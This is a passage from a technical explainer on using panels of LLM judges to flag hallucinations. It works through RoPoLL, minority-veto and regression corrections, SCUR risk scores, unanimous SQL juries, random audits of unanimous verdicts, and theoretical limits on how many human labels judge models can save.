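Here y_i is the list of scores that judge i gives for qualities such as correctness and clarity. RoPoLL finds the geometric median by starting from the average and repeatedly recalculating it, weighting each judge by one divided by its distance from the current estimate, until the estimate stops changing. Distant judges therefore count for less. When each judge gives only one score, the geometric median is the ordinary median.

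Acharya and colleagues tested this on three datasets by replacing up to half of the scores with corrupted ones. When the corrupted scores were random extremes of the scale, RoPoLL's error was about 19% lower than the average's. When they were arbitrarily large numbers, its error was lower by orders of magnitude, but a simple check that scores lie within the scale would catch most of those. The average did better when judges were merely imprecise. The paper claims that one faulty judge can bias the average without limit, but this also requires scores outside the scale. On a scale from 0 to 10, one judge in five can move the average by at most 2 points.

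RoPoLL fails when the outlier is the only judge that is right. The panel's scores for the invented date (9, 9, 8, 2 and 8) average 7.2 and have a median of 8. If 2 is the correct score, the average is off by 5.2 points and the robust estimate by 6, so RoPoLL increases the error.

This is consistent with the method's guarantee, which requires the competent judges to be right on average and the corrupted ones to be a minority. If four of five judges find an invented date plausible, both conditions fail, but the scores look just like those of four sound judges and one broken one. Acharya and colleagues note that two corrupted judges are enough to break the method in a panel of three.

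RoPoLL can still help a hallucination filter if the evaluator keeps the distances RoPoLL calculates. If a judge is far from the rest of the panel and its output is malformed, it needs to be rerun. If its output is readable, it is the only judge to have flagged a possible hallucination.

### Judges that accept too much

Robust averaging is also the wrong remedy if most judges are biased in the same direction. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models write feedback on 366 incorrect Python programs by school students, then had all 14 judge the feedback. Human experts labelled the feedback from six of the models and found about 7.5% of it invalid, because it was wrong or referred to code that didn't exist.

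Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected the most invalid feedback (53.5%) but also accepted the least valid feedback (83.8%). A judge can have high overall accuracy and still miss most invalid feedback. With 75 invalid items in 1,000, a judge that accepted 96% of valid feedback and rejected 25% of invalid feedback would be right on 907 items but miss 56 of the invalid ones. These judges date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may be less accepting. GPT-6.1 Sol, for example, raised many flags in the dental-hygiene study, though they were unverified.

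Jain and colleagues compared several voting rules by how accurately they estimated the share of valid feedback from each of the six models. A simple majority was off by up to 14.8 percentage points, partly because 9.7% of verdicts were missing or unreadable. Repairing most of these lowered the largest error to 4.8 points. The best rule was a *minority veto*, which rejects an item if at least four of the 14 judges reject it. Its largest error was 2.8 points, and missing verdicts had little effect on it. A rule requiring ten votes to accept an item did slightly worse, because it counted missing votes against the item.

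The veto's results support giving a few dissenters more weight than a majority vote does. But the veto raised the share of invalid feedback rejected only from 19.2% to 30.9%, while still accepting 95.5% of the valid feedback. A stricter veto would reject more invalid feedback, but not the roughly 26% that all 14 judges missed (a caption in the same paper gives 29%). If the judges had erred independently, each missing 75% of the invalid items, all 14 would have missed only about 2%. Rejecting every item that even one judge flagged could remove about three-quarters of the invalid items, but it could also remove up to 42% of the valid ones, since all 14 judges correctly accepted only 58% of those.

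The researchers then corrected for the judges' leniency directly. If a share g of a model's outputs is valid, and a judge accepts a share v⁺ of valid outputs and rejects a share v⁻ of invalid ones, the share it accepts overall is

P = g·v⁺ + (1 − g)(1 − v⁻)

If a judge accepts 96% of correct outputs and rejects 25% of incorrect ones, and it accepts 94.4% of a model's outputs, then the share of the model's outputs that are correct is g = (0.944 − 0.75)/(0.96 − 0.75), or about 92%. Because the denominator is small, an error of one percentage point in the acceptance rate changes g by almost five points. Jain and colleagues fitted all 14 values of g and all 28 judge rates at once, using the human labels to anchor them.

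With no labelled models, the largest error averaged 15.8 points, worse than a repaired majority vote. One labelled model matched the best veto, and five lowered the error to 1.2 points. The paper calls this a twofold improvement over the veto, but the comparison is uneven. Fitting on five of the six labelled models leaves only one for testing, so the "largest" error is a single error, whereas the veto's 2.8 points is the worst of six. The six models were also so similar that guessing each one matches the average of the other five, without using any judges, would be off by only 2.3 points on average.

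The regression also estimates how many outputs are invalid without identifying which ones. It can correct a reported hallucination rate, but it doesn't help a reviewer decide which claims to read.

### Which repairs need labels

A method that uses no labels has to assume something in their place:

| Repair | Labels needed | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity (CAPA) | Right answers to a set of test questions | Wrong options are equally tempting |
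| Selection by mutual information | Right answers for the items used to choose the panel | Judges behave the same way on new items |
| Dawid and Skene | None | Judges err independently given the label |
| Pairwise (Ising) model | None to fit, some to check | Dependence follows stable patterns between pairs |
| RoPoLL | None | Most judges are sound |
| Minority veto | Enough to choose the threshold | The threshold suits new outputs |
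| Regression correction | All outputs from at least one model | A judge's two rates are the same for every model |

A few well-chosen labels can help a lot. In the example with judges A, B and C, checking the six claims where C dissented would show that C was right on five of them. Jain and colleagues similarly suggest that, in future work, humans could label the items on which judges disagree most.

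Labelling only disputed items would miss errors that every judge accepts, such as the false founding year. No formula applied to the votes can separate these errors from true claims with the same votes. Adding a judge that catches the error, such as a stronger verifier, would help because it changes the votes.

Labels from a random sample of unanimous verdicts can show how often those verdicts are wrong. In Jain and colleagues' study, about 75 of every 1,000 feedback items were invalid. The 14 judges unanimously accepted about 20 of these, along with about 537 valid items, so roughly 3.5% of the items they unanimously accepted were invalid. An evaluator can report this rate or decide that it is too high. Identifying the 20 invalid items among the 557 requires evidence beyond the votes, such as the result of running the student's program or, for a company summary, the annual report.

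## How many errors a disagreement filter finds, and at what cost

Critics and defenders also disagree about whether an imperfect warning is worth using to decide what people review. The relevant rates are *recall*, the share of all errors that the filter sends to reviewers, and *precision*, the share of reviewed items that contain an error.

On the 1,000 MNLI items in Kohli's study, the panel was wrong on about 251 of the 681 split votes and 29 of the 319 unanimous ones. Reviewing every split item would find 90% of the errors, but it would mean reading 68% of the items. The panel was wrong on 37% of the split items, compared with 28% of all items. Reviewing 681 items at random would find about 191 errors, about 60 fewer than reviewing the split ones.

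Kohli also published the panel's accuracy for each way the votes split, which shows what a stricter threshold would do. A dissenter here is a judge that didn't choose the most common label:

| Review items with at least | Items to read | Errors found | Recall | Precision | Wrong among the unread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 dissenter | 681 | 251 | 90% | 37% | 9% |
| 2 dissenters | 503 | 213 | 76% | 42% | 13% |
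| 3 dissenters | 344 | 157 | 56% | 46% | 19% |
| 4 dissenters | 168 | 89 | 32% | 53% | 23% |

Every threshold that saves much work also loses many errors. Reading 344 items instead of 681 loses 94 of the 251 errors. Ranking items by vote entropy instead of by number of dissenters gives similar results. The 200 items with entropy above 0.684 contain about 106 errors, for a recall of 38% and a precision of 53%.

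Among the items the filter flags, the 178 with a single dissenter have the lowest error rate. The panel was wrong on about 38 of them (21%), which is below its error rate on all items. They are still more worth reviewing than the unanimous items, of which 9% were wrong. To find one error, a reviewer would need to read about two of the most divided items, five of the items with one dissenter, or eleven of the unanimous items.

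These ratios suggest that the answer to the dispute depends on how bad a missed error is compared with the effort of a review. If missing an error is worse than doing eleven reviews, as it might be in medical advice, the evaluator should have people read everything, and the filter can only set the order. If it is less bad than doing two, even the items the models disagree on most aren't worth reading. Between those limits, the filter saves people from reading items that aren't worth checking.

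The counts cover errors in the panel's verdicts on textual entailment, which is only a stand-in for hallucination. A panel checking a company summary can pass an unsupported claim or reject a supported one, and only the first mistake leaves a hallucination in the text. Kohli's counts by vote split don't separate these mistakes. They also depend on the assumption that a reviewer would always choose the label most of the 100 annotators chose, which is optimistic for ambiguous items.

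Precision would probably be much lower where errors are rare, so an evaluator can't carry over a precision figure from one set of claims to another. Kohli's judges disagreed on 90% of the items the panel got wrong and 60% of those it got right. If the same rates held for 1,000 claims with only 50 wrong verdicts, the filter would send reviewers about 612 claims, of which 45 would be errors, or one in fourteen. Judges would probably agree more often on easier claims, so this estimate is pessimistic.

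### A fixed number of reviews

Most teams have a fixed number of review hours, so they need the filter to put errors near the top of the list. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, analyse this situation. If a share π of all answers is wrong, and reviewers read a share b and find a share R of the errors, the share wrong among the unread answers is

ϱ = π(1 − R)/(1 − b)

For Kohli's split items, this gives 0.28 × 0.104/0.319, or 9.1%, which is the error rate of the unanimous votes. Recall and the remaining error rate therefore describe the same result and aren't separate evidence for a filter.

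Gulati and Wunder also prove that, for a given error rate, AUROC depends only on recall averaged over every possible share of answers reviewed, from 0% to 100%. Recall when reviewers read 80% of the answers therefore counts as much as recall when they read 5%. In one of their tests, on mathematics answers from a Qwen2.5 model, a probe of the judge's hidden states and the judge's own probability of "yes" did not have clearly different AUROCs. But with 5% of the answers reviewed, the probe found 9.3 percentage points more of the errors. An evaluator choosing between measures of disagreement should therefore compare them at the share of answers that reviewers can read.

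A small review budget also limits how many errors any filter can find. If reviewers check 50 of Kohli's 1,000 items, a perfect ranking would find 50 of the 280 errors. Checking the items with the most divided votes first would find about 26, and choosing items at random would find about 14.

### Ranking panel decisions with SCUR

Vote counts have the further weakness that they treat all unanimous votes alike. A panel whose judges each put 55% on a verdict looks the same as one whose judges each put 99% on it. *Structured Cross-fitted Uncertainty Risk* (SCUR), which *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* introduced in October 2026, uses these probabilities and needs no correct labels. It applies to judges that choose between two options, A and B:

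1. Record the probability that each judge gives to option A. Where possible, repeat this under altered conditions, such as with the two options in reverse order or with a stricter rubric.
2. On half of the items, fit a model of these probabilities.
3. For each remaining item and each judge, use the model to predict that judge's probability from the other judges' answers.
4. Calculate three warning signals from the predictions and convert each to a percentile, using a separate set of unlabelled items for comparison.
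5. Combine the percentiles into one risk score and send the items with the highest scores to reviewers.

The model in step 2 is

logit(p_ijc) = a_j q_i + b_j + δ_c + κ_jc + noise

where p_ijc is the probability that judge j gives to A on item i under condition c. The panel's shared preference on the item is q_i, a_j is how strongly the judge responds to it, and b_j is the judge's general leaning towards A. The last two terms are the effect of the condition on the whole panel and its extra effect on this judge.

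The first signal, *preference uncertainty*, is the entropy of the average predicted probability. It is highest when the panel as a whole favours neither option.

The second signal measures the mismatch between judges. It is the cross-entropy between each judge's actual probability p and the prediction p̂ from the others, averaged over the judges:

−[p log p̂ + (1 − p) log(1 − p̂)]

The signal is 0.33 when a judge gives A a 90% probability and the other judges' answers also predict 90%, but 1.47 when they predict 20%. It also rises when judges agree but are unsure, so it doesn't measure only disagreement.

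The third signal is *sensitivity to perturbation*. SCUR estimates how much reversing the options usually shifts the panel and each judge, then calculates how far such a shift would move the predicted probabilities for this item. It doesn't directly count how many votes on the item changed after the reversal.

If z_1, z_2 and z_3 are the three percentiles, written as numbers from 0 to 1, the risk score is

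SCUR = 1 − [(1 − z_1)(1 − z_2)(1 − z_3)]^(1/3)

One very high percentile is enough to produce a high score. In a comparison of two chatbot answers, all the judges preferred A, although the human label was B. The first two percentiles were 0.652 and 0.482, but the third was about 0.9998. The score was therefore 1 − (0.348 × 0.518 × 0.0002)^(1/3), or 0.967, and the item would go to a reviewer despite the unanimous vote.

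The paper compares SCUR with vote entropy and with three measures that use the judges' probabilities or the Dawid and Skene model. One of these, *predictive entropy*, is simply the entropy of the judges' average probability. The table gives AUROC for detecting wrong majority verdicts:

| Benchmark | Judges | Wrong verdicts | Vote entropy | Predictive entropy | SCUR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena (human preferences) | 17 | 34% | 0.625 | 0.674 | 0.696 |
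| HaluEval (hallucination detection) | 6 | 19% | 0.667 | 0.728 | 0.732 |
| MMLU (multiple choice) | 17 | 23% | 0.744 | 0.787 | 0.794 |
| LLMBar (following instructions) | 5 | 37% | 0.585 | 0.623 | 0.654 |
| LLMEval² (preferences) | 5 | 21% | 0.523 | 0.553 | 0.632 |

SCUR had the highest average on all five tests. On HaluEval, the only one that tested hallucination detection, its lead over predictive entropy was 0.004, well within the variation between runs. HaluEval had no altered conditions, so SCUR used only two of its signals there. Most of the improvement over counting votes came from using the judges' probabilities, which an evaluator can do with one line of arithmetic if the model's developer makes them available.

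SCUR and predictive entropy still find considerably more errors than vote entropy. If reviewers read the half of the HaluEval items that each method ranks as riskier, 7.9% of the unread half would be wrong with SCUR, 8.1% with predictive entropy and 12.9% with vote entropy. By Gulati and Wunder's formula, the reviewers would find about 80%, 79% and 67% of the errors, respectively.

### Errors made under high consensus

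SCUR's main claim concerns items on which at least 80% of the judges agree, where its average AUROC was the highest of the five methods on every benchmark. A stricter test compared only items on which the same judges had voted for the same options. Vote entropy can't distinguish such items, so its AUROC is 0.5. SCUR averaged 0.693, compared with 0.610 for predictive entropy and 0.621 for the judges' average uncertainty about their own verdicts.

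These results weaken the objection that nothing can be done about errors the panel agrees on, because the probabilities behind identical votes still contain some information. But the paper doesn't show how well SCUR ranks unanimous items alone. With five judges, an 80% consensus includes 4–1 votes, which an ordinary disagreement filter would already catch, and the comparison of identical votes covers split votes as well as unanimous ones.

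SCUR is also weakest where the judges are confident. For items where the panel's average probability for one option was at least 80%, SCUR's AUROC was 0.676 on Chatbot Arena but only 0.539 on LLMBar, which is close to chance. LLMEval² had too few errors among these items for a reliable figure. All three signals can be low if every judge is sure that the false founding year in the company summary is correct, whatever the order of the options. The researchers warn against reading a low score as a guarantee of correctness.

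Repeating verdicts under altered conditions requires more computation. On LLMBar and LLMEval², each of the five judges assessed every item under six conditions, producing thirty verdicts per item. A single verifier can score an answer in one reading.

### Unanimous juries for SQL queries

An evaluator can also accept whatever a panel of models unanimously approves and send the rest to human reviewers. In *Vibe Coding on Trial*, Ullah and Serwadda (2026) tested this rule on SQL database queries. Fifteen open models each wrote queries for 82 requests about an online shop, and the six most accurate became the judges. The researchers counted a query as correct only if it returned the same results as a human-written query on ten databases, so the labels didn't depend on anyone's opinion.

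They then formed every possible jury of one to six judges, 63 in all, and had each jury assess the 492 queries the six models had written. A jury accepted a query only if every member judged it correct. A *false acceptance* is a wrong query that the jury accepts, and a *false rejection* is a correct query that at least one member rejects.

| Jury size | False acceptances | False rejections |
|---|---|---|
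| 1 | Over 60% of wrong queries for some judges | Almost none for the most lenient judges, many for stricter ones |
| 2 or 3 | Below about 60% for the best juries | Few for the best juries |
| 4 or 5 | Low and similar across juries | More than in smaller juries |
| 6 | Continues the same trend | Continues the same trend |

Ullah and Serwadda give only approximate values, and none for the jury of six. The direction of the trend follows from the rule, since adding a judge can only reduce the number of queries accepted. To measure whether false acceptances fall faster than correct queries are lost, they used Youden's J, the share of correct queries accepted minus the share of wrong ones accepted. The best single judges scored just under 0.4, and the best pairs and trios only slightly higher.

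Suppose that 100 of 1,000 queries are wrong. A lenient jury that accepts 98% of correct queries and 60% of wrong ones would approve 942, including 60 wrong ones, and send 58 to people. A strict jury, with rates invented for this example, that accepts 60% of correct queries and 10% of wrong ones would approve 550, including 10 wrong ones, and send 450 to people. The strict jury prevents 50 more errors but requires 392 more reviews, or about eight per additional error prevented.

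The choice of judges mattered as well as their number. Juries that included both of OpenAI's open models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, were often among the best of their size. The 120b model alone had a J above 0.8 on queries by Meta's CodeLlama 34B, while CodeLlama's J on its own queries was about zero. An evaluator who uses one generator should therefore test the jury on that generator's queries. The false-acceptance rates are uncertain even with 492 queries, because five of the six models answered almost every request correctly, leaving few wrong queries to accept.

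### Auditing the unanimous items

Having people check a random sample of the unanimous items shows how many errors remain among the items nobody reads, which neither a strict jury nor a better ranking does.

The sample has to be random because a selection of suspicious cases can't be used to estimate a rate. In *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026), a study of judges that check answers against retrieved passages, people reviewed 88 selected cases. The review helped explain why the judges seemed to raise false alarms, but the researchers say it can't be used to estimate how common false alarms are.

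The reviewers should check each item against its source, because existing labels can be wrong too. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) found that on 134 of 1,500 questions about images (8.9%), every usable answer from three models was the same and contradicted the reference label. Either the label or all the models could be wrong, so the study treats them only as candidates for human review. A reviewer who looked up the false founding year on the web instead of in the annual report would find many sites that repeat it.

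Suppose that a panel checks 10,000 claims, unanimously passes 8,000 and disagrees on 2,000. Reviewers read all the disputed claims and find 400 unsupported ones. They also check 300 of the unanimous claims, chosen at random, and find no errors. If the true error rate among the unanimous claims were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)^300. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.0099

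The bound is close to 1% (roughly 3 divided by the sample size), so up to about 80 of the 8,000 claims could still be unsupported.

To estimate the error rate for all the claims, the evaluator weights each group by its share of the total:

e = W_u e_u + W_d e_d

Here W_u and W_d are the shares of unanimous and disputed claims, and e_u and e_d are their error rates. The disputed claims contribute 0.2 × 20%, or 4%, and the unanimous ones contribute at most 0.8 × 1%, so the overall error rate is between 4% and 4.8%. The filter found 400 of at most 480 errors, so its recall is at least 83%.

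Suppose the audit finds six errors in the 300 claims, or 2%. The best estimate is then 160 errors among the unanimous claims and an overall error rate of 5.6%, which puts the filter's recall at 71%. But six errors in 300 are compatible with a true rate from about 0.7% to 4.3%, so recall could be anywhere from 54% to 87%. Auditing more claims would narrow that range.

Many studies have samples too small to support strong conclusions. In *CausalVerify* (2026), one person labelled the methods used in a set of research papers. When at least three of four models agreed, their verdict always matched the person's label, but the published totals imply that such agreement occurred on only nine papers. With no mismatches in nine papers, the upper bound on the mismatch rate is 28%. When the models reached only a bare plurality, their verdict matched the label 56.2% of the time.

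The 1% bound also holds only if reviewers notice every error they read. If they noticed only a fifth of them, as the individual annotators did in Cecil and Freedman's medical study, finding nothing in 300 claims would be compatible with an error rate of 5%. Mixing in some claims with known errors would show how many the reviewers miss. The reviewers should also not see the panel's verdict, since a unanimous pass might make them less careful.

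### How many labels a judge can save

Jain and colleagues' regression combined a few human labels with many verdicts from a judge model. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) likewise builds the judge's error rates into the estimate, but allows them to differ between groups of items. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) proved in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that there is a limit to how much such methods can reduce the number of human labels an audit needs.

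They analyse an estimate of a model's accuracy that starts from the judge's average score and corrects it with human labels:

θ = (1/N) Σ s̃_i + (1/n) Σ (s_j − s̃_j)

The judge's score s̃ is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and s is the true score. The first sum covers N items that only the judge has scored, and the second covers n items that people have also labelled. If the judge passes 95% of the first group and 94% of the second, and people pass 90% of the second, the estimate is 95% − (94% − 90%) = 91%.

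The correction removes the judge's bias on average, but it adds uncertainty of its own. With the best weighting and unlimited judge scores, the method is worth as much as multiplying the number of human labels by

τ = 1/(1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's scores and the true ones. The main theorem is that ρ² can't exceed one half if the judge is no more accurate at its task than the model is at answering. A judge of this kind can therefore at best halve the number of labels needed, however many items it scores.

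Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly. A judge catches all 100 wrong answers but also fails 100 correct ones, so it is right 90% of the time, the same as the model. The judge is useful because half of the answers it fails are wrong, but ρ² is only 4/9 and τ is 1.8. An evaluator who would need 900 labels without this judge would still need 500 with it.

The proof doesn't depend on how the judge produces its score, so it also applies to the majority verdict of a panel. A slightly weaker version covers continuous scores, which would include a measure of disagreement. When Dorner and colleagues tested the method on MMLU and MT-Bench, the savings were usually smaller than the theorem allows. The savings exceeded a factor of two only when the best models of the time judged much weaker ones.

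They also show that labels are still needed when a judge agrees with people at a high rate. A judge that agrees with the true scores 85% of the time can still overstate or understate a model's accuracy by up to 15 percentage points if nearly all its mistakes are in the same direction. Without further assumptions, ranking models that differ by a point or two would require the judge to agree with the true scores more than 99% of the time for each model.

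The limit is less strict for some hallucination checks. A verifier that can consult the annual report may be much more accurate than the model that wrote the summary, and the theorem then allows larger savings, but the evaluator needs human labels to establish that the verifier is more accurate. The theorem also limits only the estimation of an error rate, not how well a judge or a panel can direct reviewers to the particular claims that need correcting.
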